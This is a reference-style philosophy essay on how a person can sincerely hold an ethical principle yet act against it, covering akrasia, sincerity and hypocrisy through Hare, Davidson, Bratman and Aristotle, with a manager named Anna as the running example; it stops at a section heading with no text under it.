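# Sincerely Holding an Ethical Principle Without Fully Understanding It, and Acting Against It

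## The question and the terms it needs

People often profess an ethical principle in good faith and then act against it. A principle here is a general rule that someone can state and apply to cases, such as "keep your promises". Someone who breaks a principle she professed may have given way to temptation, or she may never have fully understood what the principle requires. She may also be mistaken about what she cares about, or she may never have held the principle and only learned to say it.

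Philosophers since Plato have argued mostly about the person who judges one course best and freely takes another. They call this *akrasia*, Greek for a lack of mastery. Older English texts call it "incontinence", and many modern ones call it "weakness of will". The remaining explanations raise other philosophical questions: whether someone can believe what she only half understands, how well people know their own minds, and what makes a motive a person's own.

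### Anna and her meetings

Anna manages a team of eight and sincerely tells every new colleague, "never humiliate the people who work for you". In the weekly meeting, she reads her staff's mistakes aloud and names who made them. This description could fit at least four different people.

The angry Anna, furious about a missed deadline, knows that the reading humiliates them and does it anyway. If someone stopped her halfway down the list and asked whether this was the best way to handle things, she would sincerely say no.

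The unseeing Anna does not think of going through errors in a level voice as humiliation. To her, that is just information, and humiliation means shouting or mocking somebody's accent. Her understanding of the principle is partial. She can state it, discuss it, and explain quite well why humiliating people is wrong, but she does not see what the principle requires in many actual cases.

In the borrowing case, Anna repeats what good managers say. She heard the line on a training course, trusts the people who taught it, and has never asked what it would rule out in her daily work. Philosophers call it deference when someone uses a word or accepts a claim but relies on others for its exact meaning or the grounds for it.

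The image-conscious Anna thinks she cares about her staff, but she actually cares about appearing to care. If a show of rigour will impress the director more than a show of kindness, she stops considering her staff's feelings. She would be astonished and hurt to hear this. Her problem is self-opacity, a lack of reliable access to her own motives, beliefs and principles.

All four say the same sentence, and none of them is trying to fool anybody.

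### Four claims that cannot all be true

The following list was put together for this reference, not quoted from the literature, where authors mostly argue about one or two of these claims at a time.

1. Anna sincerely holds the principle.
2. Whoever holds a principle grasps what it means.
3. Whoever holds a principle and grasps it acts on it when she can.
4. Anna could have acted on the principle, and she did not.

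Each has some support. Anna passes the ordinary tests of good faith. It is odd to credit someone with a principle she doesn't understand. A rule that makes no difference to what a person does seems to be only for show. Nobody forced Anna to take the list.

Yet the four claims cannot all be true. By (1), Anna holds the principle, so by (2) she grasps it. Since she both holds and grasps it, by (3) she acts on it whenever she can. By (4), she could have acted on it in Monday's meeting, so she did. But also by (4), she did not. Any three of the claims are consistent, so giving up one is enough to remove the contradiction, and the dispute is over which one to give up.

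Denying (1) means holding that Anna never held the principle, however honestly she professed it. Denying (2) means accepting that someone can hold a principle she only partly understands. Denying (3) means accepting that someone can hold a principle, understand it, be able to follow it, and still break it. Denying (4) means holding either that Anna could not have acted otherwise or that she did not break the principle.

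At first sight, the unseeing Anna looks like a counterexample to (2) and the angry Anna to (3), while the image-conscious Anna suggests that (1) is false. Whether the borrowing Anna ever held the principle depends on whether deferring to people who know better is a way of holding it. If it is, she holds a principle she does not grasp.

Each of these classifications can be disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) explains that R. M. Hare thought sincere assent to a rule includes acting on it where one can, so he would question whether the angry Anna really assents. Socrates denied that anyone who believes another course is better will continue with the worse one. Another encyclopedia entry called *Weakness of Will* says Gary Watson argued in 1977 that weak-willed people cannot resist their desires and are to blame for never having developed ordinary self-control.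 Watson's view implies that (4) is false of Anna.

"Could" and "grasp" need precise definitions, or the contradiction is too easy to escape. "Could" means that Anna was physically and psychologically able to leave the list in her drawer, and that she knew the plain facts about who was in the room and whose mistakes these were. Suppose she had believed that her microphone was off and she was only rehearsing. She would then have broken her rule because she was mistaken about the facts, while still holding and grasping her principle, and (4) would be false of her. "Grasp" covers the remaining step of seeing that facts like these amount to humiliation. Someone might draw that boundary elsewhere and insist that if Anna doesn't see this, she still understands her rule perfectly well and merely applies it badly. In that case, her example counts against (3) instead of (2).

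Claim (3) is also much stronger than judgment internalism, on which judging that one ought to do something necessarily brings *some* motivation to do it. Other motives can outweigh that motivation, so an internalist can reject (3), provided that Anna, when angry, is still at least slightly motivated to put the list away.

### Sincerity, lying and hypocrisy

Claim (1) conflates Anna's good faith in saying the words with her actually having the principle. Most of the trouble with the image-conscious Anna comes from failing to distinguish the two.

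Lying is the easiest term to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definition: a liar makes a statement to another person, believes it to be false, and intends the other person to believe it true. Whether the statement is actually false doesn't matter. A man who sincerely announces that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction does not lie, even if it has none. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is false, so he lies, even though the comrade happens to be there. None of the four Annas lies by this standard. A fifth Anna would lie if, at a job interview, she said the line about humiliation while believing that fear keeps a team sharp.

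Sincerity is harder to define, because philosophers disagree about what it is. In *Straight talk*, Eriksson (2009) describes the orthodox view that a speech act is sincere if and only if the speaker has the state of mind it expresses. He considers a man who wrongly believes that he likes cherries and says "Cherries, yummy". On the orthodox view the man is not sincere, which seems unfair because he is doing his best to tell the truth about himself. On a rival view, which Eriksson finds in the work of Michael Ridge, a speaker is sincere if he believes he has the state of mind that he believes his words express. This view counts both the man and the image-conscious Anna as sincere.

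Following the rival view, this report calls Anna's avowal sincere if she states the principle as her own, believes that it is her own, and does not intend to deceive. The orthodox view would make every mistaken avowal insincere by definition, which would rule out the case of a woman who is honest but wrong about herself. This definition is a choice, and others are useful too. *The Trouble with Being Sincere* (2011) offers counterexamples to the simple account of insincerity and to its main competitors, including the one based on what a speaker believes she believes. The line between sincerity and insincerity may not be sharp, since Marsili, in *Lying and Insincerity*, argues that insincerity can vary in degree when a speaker is uncertain.

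A sincere avowal in this sense is modest evidence, because even when nobody doubts a speaker's sincerity, what she says is only as reliable as her self-knowledge, as Moran points out in *Problems of Sincerity* (2005). Moran also describes a student who, in an exam, competently gives the lectures' account of the causes of the American Civil War without being convinced by it. He knows he is not speaking for himself, and he deceives no one, because the teacher only wants to know whether he followed the course. The borrowing Anna resembles him up to a point, but she thinks she is speaking for herself.

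There is disagreement about what holding a principle requires beyond sincerely avowing it. One candidate is commitment, as described in *Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency*. A person is committed to a norm when she judges that it has some standing, such as being binding, and is at least somewhat motivated to comply *because* she judges so. The angry Anna can meet that test even while she reads from the list. The image-conscious Anna does not meet it, because she is motivated to treat people decently when others will notice, not by a judgment that the norm has standing.

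Someone who acts against a principle may also be accused of hypocrisy. *Hypocrisy, Change of Mind, and Weakness of Will* (1999) notes that all three typically involve a mismatch between what people say and what they do, and that the boundaries between them are fuzzy. *Hypocrisy as Either Deception or Akrasia* (2019) counts as a hypocrite both someone who professes a moral belief he does not have and someone who sincerely thinks gambling is wrong but occasionally gambles and feels guilty about it. On this view, the wrong lies in the deception or the weakness, and the word "hypocrisy" adds nothing. A deceptive hypocrite need not act against the principle he professes. He might preach giving money to every homeless person he meets, with no intention of giving any, but live in a town where he never meets one.

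*Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency* defines hypocrisy differently. A preacher sincerely condemns a practice, engages in it once, is overcome with guilt, confesses and resigns. He is weak, but "hypocrite" seems the wrong word. If he instead continues the practice, avoids thinking about it to protect his self-image, and keeps blaming others for it, he is a hypocrite, although his condemnation is as sincere as before. The paper explains that hypocrisy requires an inconsistency that manifests a vice or a vicious attitude, such as complacency or self-righteousness. So an angry Anna who apologises on Tuesday is not a hypocrite, but one who spends Tuesday berating a junior manager for reading out mistakes, while excusing herself, probably is. This account seems closer to how people use the word. Which account is right matters little for the question about Anna, because both allow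 a hypocrite to be sincere, so calling her one leaves open whether she held her principle.

### Akrasia and breach

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why akrasia is puzzling by comparing two choices. Jimmy picks a chocolate mousse over a bowl of dry cereal, though he judges the cereal healthier. His choice isn't puzzling, because he evidently thinks the mousse is better on the whole. Joseph's choice is puzzling because he picks one option while convinced that another is better *all things considered*. He acts against his better judgment. An agent's better judgment is their own verdict on which option is best overall, and it may be quite wrong.

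Donald Davidson, in a paper of 1970 that had an enormous influence on later work, defined akratic action by three conditions. A person acts akratically in doing something if and only if

- she does it intentionally;
- she believes that an alternative is open to her;
- she judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered.

Two cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will* show why the act has to be intentional. A parent decides not to turn on the light beside a sleeping baby, but sneezes violently and hits the switch. A man thinks it best not to send a valentine to Margery Morningstar and sends one to Margery Eveningstar, not knowing that they are the same woman. He sends the card intentionally, but not under the description "sending a valentine to Margery Morningstar." The condition about alternatives is meant to ensure that the action is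 free. Davidson seems also to have wanted the action to be uncompelled, though his official wording does not say so. Most writers add that the person must hold the judgment at the moment of acting, since otherwise she may have changed her mind. The angry Anna meets all these conditions. She reads from the list on purpose, she knows that she could take people aside one at a time, and with the list in her hand she judges that this would be better.

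An agent breaks a principle when they act contrary to it, whatever they think of the act. This differs from akrasia, which is acting against one's own judgment at the time and need not involve an ethical principle.

The unseeing Anna breaks her principle without akrasia, because she does what she thinks is best, which is to read out the mistakes. *Hypocrisy as Either Deception or Akrasia* gives a simpler case, a teetotaller who orders wine because he never learned that it contains alcohol. *Weakness of Will* summarises Amélie Rorty's list of several places where practical reasoning can go wrong. A person can accept a general rule that clashes with her own ends, misread her situation, fail to draw the conclusion, or draw it and fail to act. Only the last of these failures is akrasia in the strict sense.

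A person can also knowingly break a principle because she judges that doing so is best. Suppose that one of the mistakes on Anna's list nearly caused a gas explosion. She thinks everyone must hear about it at once, and she knows that reading it out will humiliate the man responsible. She judges it best, all things considered, and reads it out. Her rule allowed no exceptions. She held it, understood it, and could have kept it, yet she broke it without being weak-willed. This case alone is a problem for claim (3). A defender of the claim would have to reply that her principle really allowed rare exceptions, or that she gave it up at that moment.

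Akrasia without breaking a principle is just as common. Someone who pours another glass of wine, while judging that he ought to go to bed because he has important work in the morning, need not be breaking any moral rule. J. L. Austin describes calmly taking two portions of ice cream at a college dinner when there is one for each person, and allows that he may be "even conceivably (but why necessarily?) going against my principles". Akrasia can even lead someone to keep a principle. Anna might come back from a seminar persuaded that public shaming gets results, decide that all things considered she should read out the list, and on Monday be unable to bring herself to do it, though nothing prevents her. Philosophers call this inverse akrasia. She acts against her better judgment but does exactly what her old principle requires, which may suggest that she held the principle more firmly than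 she knew.

So a verdict comes between the principle and the act, and a person can depart from the principle in reaching the verdict or depart from the verdict in acting. The manager with the gas leak departs from her rule in reaching her verdict. The angry Anna reaches the verdict that her rule supports and then does something else. Hare thought this second kind of departure impossible for anyone who sincerely accepts the verdict and is able to act on it.

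## Whether sincere assent to a principle requires acting on it

Hare's reason was a view about what moral words are for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he drew on emotivism and on Kant. The emotivists held that moral language expresses feelings and influences other people's. Hare agreed with them that there are no moral facts, at least in any full-blooded sense, for moral judgments to describe, but he objected to reducing moral talk to emotional manipulation. He learnt from lectures on Kant to think of commands as subject to reason, so that one command can follow logically from another. On his view, a command follows from "I ought to put this list away", though the sentence is not itself a command.

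### From "I ought" to "let me"

Hare (1952), in *The Language of Morals*, found two ingredients in almost every decision: a principle, and a statement of what one would be doing if one took this or that option. Someone who holds her tongue because her remark would be false combines "never say what is false" with the knowledge that this remark is false. Anna can likewise combine her rule with the recognition that reading the list would humiliate her staff, and conclude that she ought not to read it. Hare's argument concerns what it takes to accept a conclusion like that. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, it runs as follows:

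- Judgments such as "I ought to do *a*" are there to steer what people do.
- A judgment can do this only if an answer to "What shall I do?" follows from it.
- No description of the facts answers that question. Only a command to oneself does: "Let me do *a*."
- So "I ought to do *a*" entails "Let me do *a*."
- Anyone who assents to a judgment also assents to what it entails. Assenting to "I ought to do *a*" therefore involves assenting to "Let me do *a*."
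- Sincerely assenting to a command addressed to oneself means carrying it out, if the moment has come and one is physically and psychologically able to.
- So if someone can do *a* now and does not, she does not genuinely judge that she ought to.

The early steps are plausible. Anna can learn any number of facts, such as that the reading will take ten minutes and that a junior engineer will blush, without deciding what to do. "I ought not to read this out" is a different sort of thought, and it would be odd for her to think it and then still ask whether to start reading.

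The argument depends mostly on the step from assent to action, which Hare called a tautology. He models this step on belief, since whoever sincerely assents to a statement believes it. Commands differ from statements in what is at fault when words and world don't match. If Anna tells a colleague that the list is in the drawer when it is on the table, her statement is wrong. If she tells him to put it in the drawer and he leaves it on the table, the fault is in what he did. Accepting a command therefore has to involve more than belief. For Hare, it involves an overriding desire, which amounts to an intention when the command is to oneself and looks practicable. The desire must be overriding, so if Anna really wants to spare her staff but her anger is stronger, Hare's account does not count her desire as assent.

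Hare accepted the consequence in full. If Anna reads the list when she could have put it away, he held, it *follows* that she did not judge that she ought to put it away, much as it follows that a married man is not a bachelor. This is stronger than the claim, which plenty of people would accept, that what a manager does in meetings is better evidence of her principles than what she says in speeches.

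Nearly everyone first objects that "I ought to" does not seem to entail "I will". Someone who shares Hare's doubts about moral facts could avoid this problem by letting "ought" express something looser, such as a wish or an aspiration, since people often have these without acting on them. Hare knew of the objection and was encouraged that Socrates and Aristotle face much the same one.

Assent to a judgment also may not carry over to everything the judgment entails. "Post the letter" seems to entail "post the letter or burn it", since nobody can obey the first without obeying the second. Yet a woman who tells herself to post a letter has hardly told herself to post it or burn it. Hare defended the inference by arguing that the second command only conversationally suggests that burning the letter would do, and that the original command cancels this suggestion. The puzzle barely affects his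 main argument, because "let me do *a*" is meant to be the practical point of "I ought to do *a*", not a remote consequence of it. But it is a reminder that people do not consciously accept everything that follows from what they accept.

Hare's argument doesn't apply to the unseeing Anna, because it covers only someone who has reached a verdict about the act in front of her. Anna's rule and the facts together may entail that she should put the list away, but she doesn't recognise that reading it in a level voice is humiliation, so she never gives herself that order.

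The manager with the gas leak, who judged it best to humiliate one man to warn everybody, poses a different problem, and Hare has a reply to it. He describes a learner driver who has a rule of always signalling before he stops. When a child leaps in front of the car, the driver keeps both hands on the wheel instead of signalling. From then on he accepts the rule with an exception for emergencies, and Hare insists that the driver made a decision of principle even on the spur of the moment. By the same reasoning, the manager revised "never humiliate" to "never humiliate, except to prevent a disaster", so she did not break a rule that she still held.

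Hare counts a breach as a revision of the principle only if the person decides that cases of this kind *should* be exceptions. If every breach counted, nobody could ever break a principle, and the reply would be worthless. The angry Anna makes no such decision. She doesn't think that a missed deadline makes public readings acceptable, and she would be appalled to see another manager adopt that rule. So Hare needs a different explanation of her case.

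### Medea and the inverted commas

Hare thought that some people who seem to act against what they think they ought to do could not have done otherwise. His example, in *Freedom and Reason* (1963), is Medea, who in Greek legend kills her children to punish the husband who deserted her. She may sincerely judge that she ought to spare them, but Hare thought her passions made her psychologically unable to do so. His argument that sincere assent requires action applies only to people who are able to act.

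Hare thought that others use the word "ought" in what he called an "inverted-commas" sense, as if it were in quotation marks. When such a person says "I know I really ought to stop", he means that most people, or those whose opinion carries authority in these matters, would say he ought to stop. He is reporting their value judgment without making one of his own.

Hare can say that Anna could not have acted on her principle (the Medea diagnosis), which denies claim (4), or that she does not hold it (the inverted-commas diagnosis), which denies claim (1). Both diagnoses preserve claim (3). Hare can also account fairly well for the borrowing Anna. She learned from a training course what good managers say, and her "ought" may mean no more than "the trainers would tell me to". Unlike the speaker in Hare's typical case, though, she believes she is speaking for herself. On this reading, she would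 be sincere in the ordinary sense of speaking in good faith, but she would not be giving sincere assent in Hare's much more demanding sense.

The angry Anna fits neither diagnosis comfortably. If the director opened the door halfway through the reading and Anna at once turned the list face down and moved on to the holiday rota, that would suggest she could have stopped all along. And if she went on thinking public readings wrong even though every manager in the company approved of them, then by "ought" she would be reporting nobody's opinion but her own. It seems easy to suppose both things about her at once.

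Someone might answer that the director's arrival gave her a power she had lacked a minute earlier. Gary Watson's 1977 argument supports this answer better than Medea does. In Tappolet's account in *Self-control and Akrasia*, Watson asks why the weak person fails to resist, assuming that she could. If Anna chose not to resist, she has changed her judgment about what to do, and is reckless, not weak. If she made too little effort because more did not seem worth it, she has again changed her judgment. If she underestimated the effort she would need, she made a mistake, which is a different fault from akrasia. With these explanations ruled out, it begins to look as if she was unable to resist.

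Michael Smith's solution, which Tappolet also reports, is that a compulsive person lacks the capacity to bring her desires into line with her judgment, whereas a weak person has the capacity but fails to exercise it. Watson can still ask why the weak person failed to exercise it, but there may not always be an answer of the kind he wants. A good pianist sometimes misses a note well within her ability, and nobody infers that she was incapable of playing it. The comparison is limited, because the pianist misses the note by accident and Anna reads the list on purpose.

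### Austin at dinner

J. L. Austin's example of taking two portions of ice cream counts against the view that every lapse is a small version of Medea's. Austin gives in to temptation and takes the second portion, but he doesn't lose control of himself, snatching it from the dish and wolfing it down in front of his horrified colleagues. "We often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse", he writes, and he blames Plato and Aristotle for the confusion between giving in to temptation and losing control.

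His calm removes the usual reason for positing a compulsion, though it doesn't quite prove that he could have stopped, since someone might be compelled and still be calm. Tappolet uses Jeanette Kennett's distinction between intentional and normative self-control to explain how someone can be in control of an act and still fail to govern himself. Intentional self-control is the capacity to bring one's actions into line with one's intentions, and normative self-control is the capacity to bring one's actions into line with one's self. Austin at the dish has plenty of intentional self-control, so if he lacks anything, it is normative self-control.

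Hare could still say that Austin thinks only that the other diners would call it greedy, so his "ought" is in inverted commas. The story doesn't exclude this, because Austin deliberately leaves open whether he is going against his principles at all. His case therefore counts strongly against Hare's other diagnosis but hardly at all against this one. A counterexample to Hare requires adding that Austin himself judges, as he takes the second portion, that he ought to leave it. That addition seems harmless, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that both of Hare's diagnoses fit some people but don't cover every case.

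Tappolet argues that this is more than a clash of intuitions, because the sceptic about akrasia bears the burden of proof. The definition of akrasia contains no obvious contradiction, cases that satisfy it are easy to imagine, and people hold one another responsible for akratic acts in a way that would be unfair if the urges were irresistible. She allows that many apparent cases have another explanation. A woman reaching for her third chocolate mousse may believe in a general way that she should not have it without actively judging so at that moment, or she may have the vague aim of eating less, which no single dessert violates. But rejecting all the cases would require a reason to think that such an explanation is always true.

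Hare held that his conclusion is true by definition. A case can still show that the definition departs from what people mean by the word, even though it cannot refute the definition. If Anna judges that the reading is wrong, says so, means it, and could stop but doesn't, most people would say she assents to "I ought to stop". A philosopher who says she does not assent is using a stricter notion of assent. Hare later softened his position somewhat in a 1992 encyclopedia article, where he acknowledged that different things go wrong in different cases of weakness. He allowed that the explanation might sometimes involve something like Plato's division of the soul into parts, which Plato designed to allow for people who consciously contradict themselves.

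### What else could show assent

If action is not the test of assent, something else has to distinguish the angry Anna from someone who only claims to accept the rule. *The Criteria of Assent to a Moral Rule* (Horsburgh, 1954) took up this question in the journal *Mind* two years after Hare's book. The natural candidates are remorse, self-criticism, effort and criticism of other people, and each has its own weakness.

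Anna's remorse is some evidence that she sincerely accepts her rule, but it is not conclusive. She feels sick on Monday evening about what she did, and it is hard to see why she would unless she were judging herself by the rule. But remorse comes after the act, so it may show only what she thinks by then. It can also outlast assent. A man with a strict religious upbringing may feel guilty about gardening on a Sunday decades after he stopped believing it was wrong. Anna may also be mistaking fear that the staff now dislike her for remorse.

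Self-criticism is more precise, because Anna can say what she did wrong and which rule she broke. She can also criticize herself while she acts, as when she thinks "this is vile" while turning to page two. But self-criticism consists largely of more avowals, so anyone who doubted that her original statement of the rule expressed a real commitment will have similar doubts about her statement that she has broken it.

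Effort is harder to fake than words. If Anna leaves the list at home one week, asks a colleague to chair the meeting the next, and on the third Monday puts the list under her laptop before taking it out, her attempts to avoid reading it are evidence of real motivation, which words cannot provide. But assent does not require effort, since Austin apparently makes none, and people can make an effort for other reasons, such as avoiding a complaint to the personnel department.

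When Anna criticizes others for breaking the rule, she shows that she thinks it applies beyond her own case. If she protests when another manager reads out mistakes, even though protesting puts her at some disadvantage, she is expressing more than a personal taste. But criticism alone is probably the weakest of these signs, because people often hold others to a rule while quietly exempting themselves.

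These signs support one another because each has a different alternative explanation. Fear of being disliked might explain the remorse but not the protest against another manager, and a wish to look principled might explain the protest but not the list she left at home when nobody knew. An Anna who shows all of these signs after one bad Monday very plausibly assents to her rule. If the readings continue every week for ten years, with remorse after each one but no change, the case gets weaker, and at some point an observer may reasonably conclude that the remorse has become part of the routine. So Hare was right that conduct bears on which principles a person accepts, and Tappolet's burden of proof does not change that, but the other signs cast doubt on whether a single act can settle the matter.

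### Where Davidson's weak-willed agent stops

Donald Davidson wanted to keep some of Hare's link between judgment and action while admitting that akrasia happens. He conceded that "there is no proving such actions exist", but was absolutely certain that they do. In his view people deny it because they are attracted to two principles:

- If an agent wants to do *a* more than she wants to do *b*, and believes herself free to do either, then she will intentionally do *a* if she does either of them intentionally.
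- An agent who judges that *a* is the better of the two also wants to do *a* more.

The first principle links wanting to acting, and the second links judging to wanting. Together, they seem to rule out akrasia. If Anna judges that private talks would be better than the reading, she wants the private talks more. If she wants them more and thinks she is free to choose, she will not intentionally do the reading instead. Davidson accepted both principles, or something close to them, and tried to reconcile them with akrasia by examining what "judges" means.

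He found it in the difference between weighing reasons and reaching a conclusion. When Anna deliberates, she makes judgments of several forms:

- *Prima facie*: in light of how good it would feel to let them have it, the reading is better. In light of how it would humiliate them, private talks are better.
- *All things considered*: in light of everything relevant that I can think of, private talks are better.
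- *Unconditional*, or "all-out": private talks are better.

A prima facie judgment is about what some considerations favour, so Anna can make several that point in opposite directions without contradicting herself. Davidson claims that the all-things-considered judgment has the same form. It takes in every consideration she has, but it is still only about what those considerations favour, and no unconditional judgment follows from it by logic alone.

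The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the gap with Hercule Poirot, who finds that the murder weapon belongs to Colonel Mustard, that Mustard has an alibi, and so on. Poirot may decide that the evidence so far points on balance to Mustard, yet want more evidence before concluding that Mustard did it.

Davidson's weak-willed agent, like Poirot, stops short of an unconditional conclusion. The angry Anna judges that all her reasons taken together favour private talks, but she never concludes unconditionally that private talks are better. Davidson's two principles apply only to unconditional judgments, so what she does is consistent with them. Holton's lecture notes, *Akrasia* (2009), add that the agent forms an unconditional judgment in favour of the other act, based on only some of her reasons. A man who eats a cake against his better judgment acts only on how delicious it is,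 and not also on his health, which matters more. Anna likewise acts on how satisfying the reading would be.

In doing so, Anna violates what Davidson called the principle of continence, the rational requirement to do what one judges best on the basis of all available relevant reasons. Holton compares it to the rule that one should believe the hypothesis supported by all the evidence, not the one supported by a favourite piece of it. Breaking the principle is irrational but not self-contradictory. Anna has a reason to read the list, since it would relieve her anger. But as she sees it, she has no reason to read it *rather than* take people aside, so she cannot make sense of what she is doing.

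Unlike Hare's account, this one allows Anna to make the all-things-considered judgment sincerely, be able to act on it, and still read the list. But this holds only if she stopped short of concluding unconditionally that private talks are better. If she had drawn that conclusion, Davidson, like Hare, would have to deny that she freely and intentionally read the list instead.

### Sam and the bottle

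Michael Bratman thought that people do act against their own sincere judgment of what is best. In a 1979 paper he describes Sam, who is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine although he has to get up early with a clear head. A friend drops in and, noticing how much stronger the reasons for abstaining are, asks how Sam can have thought it best to drink. Sam replies that he would have to be an idiot to think that, and that he is drinking even though he thinks it would be best to abstain.

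Davidson's theory requires that Sam has concluded only that his reasons favor abstaining, not that abstaining is best. But Sam has no doubts about his verdict, unlike Poirot, who is waiting for another clue. If the case is possible as Bratman describes it, and it seems to be, then someone can also act against her unconditional judgment.

Davidson can reply that Sam never makes an unconditional judgment in favor of abstaining. As Holton notes, Davidson equates an unconditional judgment with an intention, and Sam plainly doesn't intend to abstain, since he is pouring another glass. But when Sam says "it would be best to abstain", he appears to be making a finished evaluation, not stating an intention. Davidson's list doesn't include a judgment that is as firm as an intention without being one. His theory then protects the link between judgment and action much as Hare's did, by reserving a special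 sense of "judgment" for whatever the person ends up acting on.

Alfred Mele rejects the principle linking judgment to wanting. On his view, how strongly an agent wants something can differ from how highly she values it. One cause is proximity, since a reward close at hand can motivate her more than she thinks, on reflection, it should. Anna knows that her team's trust is worth more than the relief of letting her anger out, but the relief is ten seconds away, and she will have or lack the trust next spring. Michael Stocker makes the related point that mood, energy and interest affect whether people are moved by what they value, and depression would be an obvious explanation of Sam's case.

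Sarah Buss defends the link that Mele rejects. She argues that nobody can force a person to intend one thing while she prefers another, since a threat works only by changing what she prefers. If preferring an act is the same as judging it better, then anyone who acts against her better judgment is not acting freely and intentionally. Tappolet questions whether preferring and judging better are the same. On one account, judging private talks better means judging that it would be *fitting* to prefer them. Anna can judge that a preference would be fitting without having it, as people do when they agree that they ought to prefer a quiet evening with their relatives.

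Mele's view also has a difficulty. If a want can move Anna despite everything she thinks about its object, it may look like an outside force acting on her. An agent who is horrified at the thought of doing something, and then finds herself doing it, seems closer to Medea than to Austin. Smith's distinction between lacking a capacity and failing to use it is one way to distinguish the two cases, but it requires an account of when a person has the capacity, and nobody in this debate has given one that the others accept.

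Proximity can also change the judgment itself. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that people have a pervasive tendency to prefer smaller, sooner rewards over larger, later ones. If Anna's evaluation reverses as the meeting approaches, she judges private talks best on Sunday and the reading best on Monday at ten. She acts on her judgment both times, so her case poses no problem for Hare. She still went wrong in dropping her resolution. On Sunday she resolved to stay calm because she expected to be furious on Monday, and she then dropped the resolution because she was furious. Richard Holton has argued that this is what people ordinarily mean by weakness of will.

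Such reversals surely happen, but that gives a sceptic about akrasia no reason to think they always do. Alison McIntyre also points out that treating akrasia as the worse failing has an odd consequence. A woman who breaks her resolution and persuades herself that the reading is best would escape the charge of irrationality, while a woman who breaks it knowing she shouldn't would not. McIntyre thinks akrasia is usually the lesser failing, and that staying clear about one's reasons while giving in is "a modest accomplishment". That seems right about Anna, who is easier to reason with on Tuesday if she knows that she is doing wrong.

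### Why a breach is puzzling at all

Despite the case of Sam, Bratman rejects "extreme externalism", the view that judgment and motivation have no necessary connection. On that view, people sometimes want to do what they judge best and sometimes don't, so akrasia needs no special explanation.

Hare wrote that, on such a view, thinking something the best thing to do and not doing it would be no odder than thinking a stone the roundest in the vicinity and picking up another one. But it is odder, since nobody asks why a walker left the roundest stone on the beach, whereas people do wonder whether the verdict Joseph chose against was really his.

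Bratman further objects that extreme externalism distorts ordinary action as well as weak action. If it were true, thinking about what would be best would have no closer tie to deciding what to do than thinking about what would be chic, which people would take into account only if they cared about being chic. Yet people work out what is best *in order to* decide what to do. An account of akrasia should not make this unintelligible, and Mele, who loosens the tie more than most, gives the same warning.

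The amoralist, who uses moral words as competently as anyone but does not care about morality, is the hardest test of the tie between assent and action. Suppose that Anna has a colleague, Ruth, who is better than Anna at recognising humiliation, can explain why it is wrong, and gets the difficult cases right. Ruth still reads out her own team's mistakes every week without reluctance or remorse. She says that this is wrong and that its wrongness does not interest her. She is not akratic, because she feels no struggle and perhaps has no better judgment that she acts against.

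Judgment internalism implies that Ruth's case is impossible as described, since judging an act wrong would give her at least some motivation to avoid it. David Brink and other critics of internalism think she is conceivable, and that internalism is therefore false. An internalist can reply that Ruth uses "wrong" in what Hare called the "inverted commas" sense, meaning only that other people would call the readings wrong. But that reply fits badly with her skill in new cases, where there is no established opinion to report and she might well disagree with everyone else in the building.

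A better reply is that someone can use a word competently without making the judgment it normally expresses. A man with no sense of taste could work in a restaurant for years and learn to say "delicious" of exactly the right dishes, including new ones, but most people would say that he doesn't find any of them delicious. The internalist thinks that "wrong" is like "delicious", and that Ruth identifies wrong acts without judging them wrong in the full sense. Her critic thinks that "wrong" is more like "poisonous", which someone can use sincerely and with full understanding without caring who gets ill. Ruth's behaviour fits both accounts equally well, so we can't tell from her example alone which is right.

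Michael Smith's version of internalism is weaker. An agent who judges that she has to do something is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. Tappolet, following Sarah Stroud, points out that this preserves the difference between practical judgments and mere descriptions, and leaves akrasia possible. It also explains why a breach is puzzling. Something has gone wrong in the agent, whereas nothing has gone wrong in the walker who leaves the roundest stone behind. *Weakness of the Will*, another encyclopedia entry, describes the fault as a failure of coherence, as when a student freely goes to a party while believing that it would be best to stay in and study. Some philosophers, including Nomy Arpaly, deny that acting against one's better judgment is always the less rational choice, though Tappolet reads even them as allowing that it involves some irrationality.

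On Smith's view, the angry Anna can hold her principle, judge that she ought to put the list away, and still read it, so claim (3) is false of her. Even if she had no motivation to put it away, that would not prove she had stopped judging that she ought to. If Sam's depression were deep enough, he might have no inclination to abstain, and he could still think that he ought to.

Ruth is a harder case for Smith because she does not seem incoherent. Holton's notes distinguish what a person judges *morally* best from what she judges best in other ways, and Ruth may make only the moral judgment. If she thinks the readings are wrong but that she has most reason overall to continue them, her conduct agrees with her overall judgment. To call her irrational, Smith would have to show that judging an act wrong commits a person to thinking she has reason not to do it. That claim about what morality is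 is much more controversial than the claim that people are unreasonable when they act against their own overall judgments.

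## Aristotle on having knowledge and only saying the words

Hare and Davidson both preserve the link between judgment and action by denying that Anna, when angry, has made the relevant kind of judgment. She may instead have made it on Sunday and partly lost her grasp of it by ten on Monday. Aristotle gave an account of this kind in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, in the fourth century BC. He reports that most people think akratic people know they are acting badly and do it because of passion, whereas Socrates thought that nobody acts against knowledge. In Book 7, chapter 3, Aristotle tries to do justice to both views by distinguishing several meanings of "she knows".

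Aristotle's notion of akrasia is narrower than Davidson's. Müller (2015), in *Aristotle on Actions from Lack of Control*, points out that Aristotle's akratic acts against a decision, which is a desire formed by deliberating about what is good and not just an opinion about what would be best. The decision must also be correct, as Erginel (2016) explains in *Akrasia and conflict in the Nicomachean Ethics*. A man who wrongly believes that fish is bad for him and cannot resist grilled salmon is akratic only in a qualified sense. So is anyone who gives way to anger, including Anna, because Aristotle applies the word without qualification only to people who give way to bodily pleasures such as food and sex. This makes little difference here, since he lists anger among the passions that interfere with knowledge.

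Aristotle first rejects the suggestion that akratic people never had knowledge, only opinions, which give way easily. He replies that some people are as sure of their opinions as others are of what they know. His account therefore applies equally to a principle that Anna firmly believes, whether or not anyone can *know* such a thing.

### Knowledge that someone has but is not using

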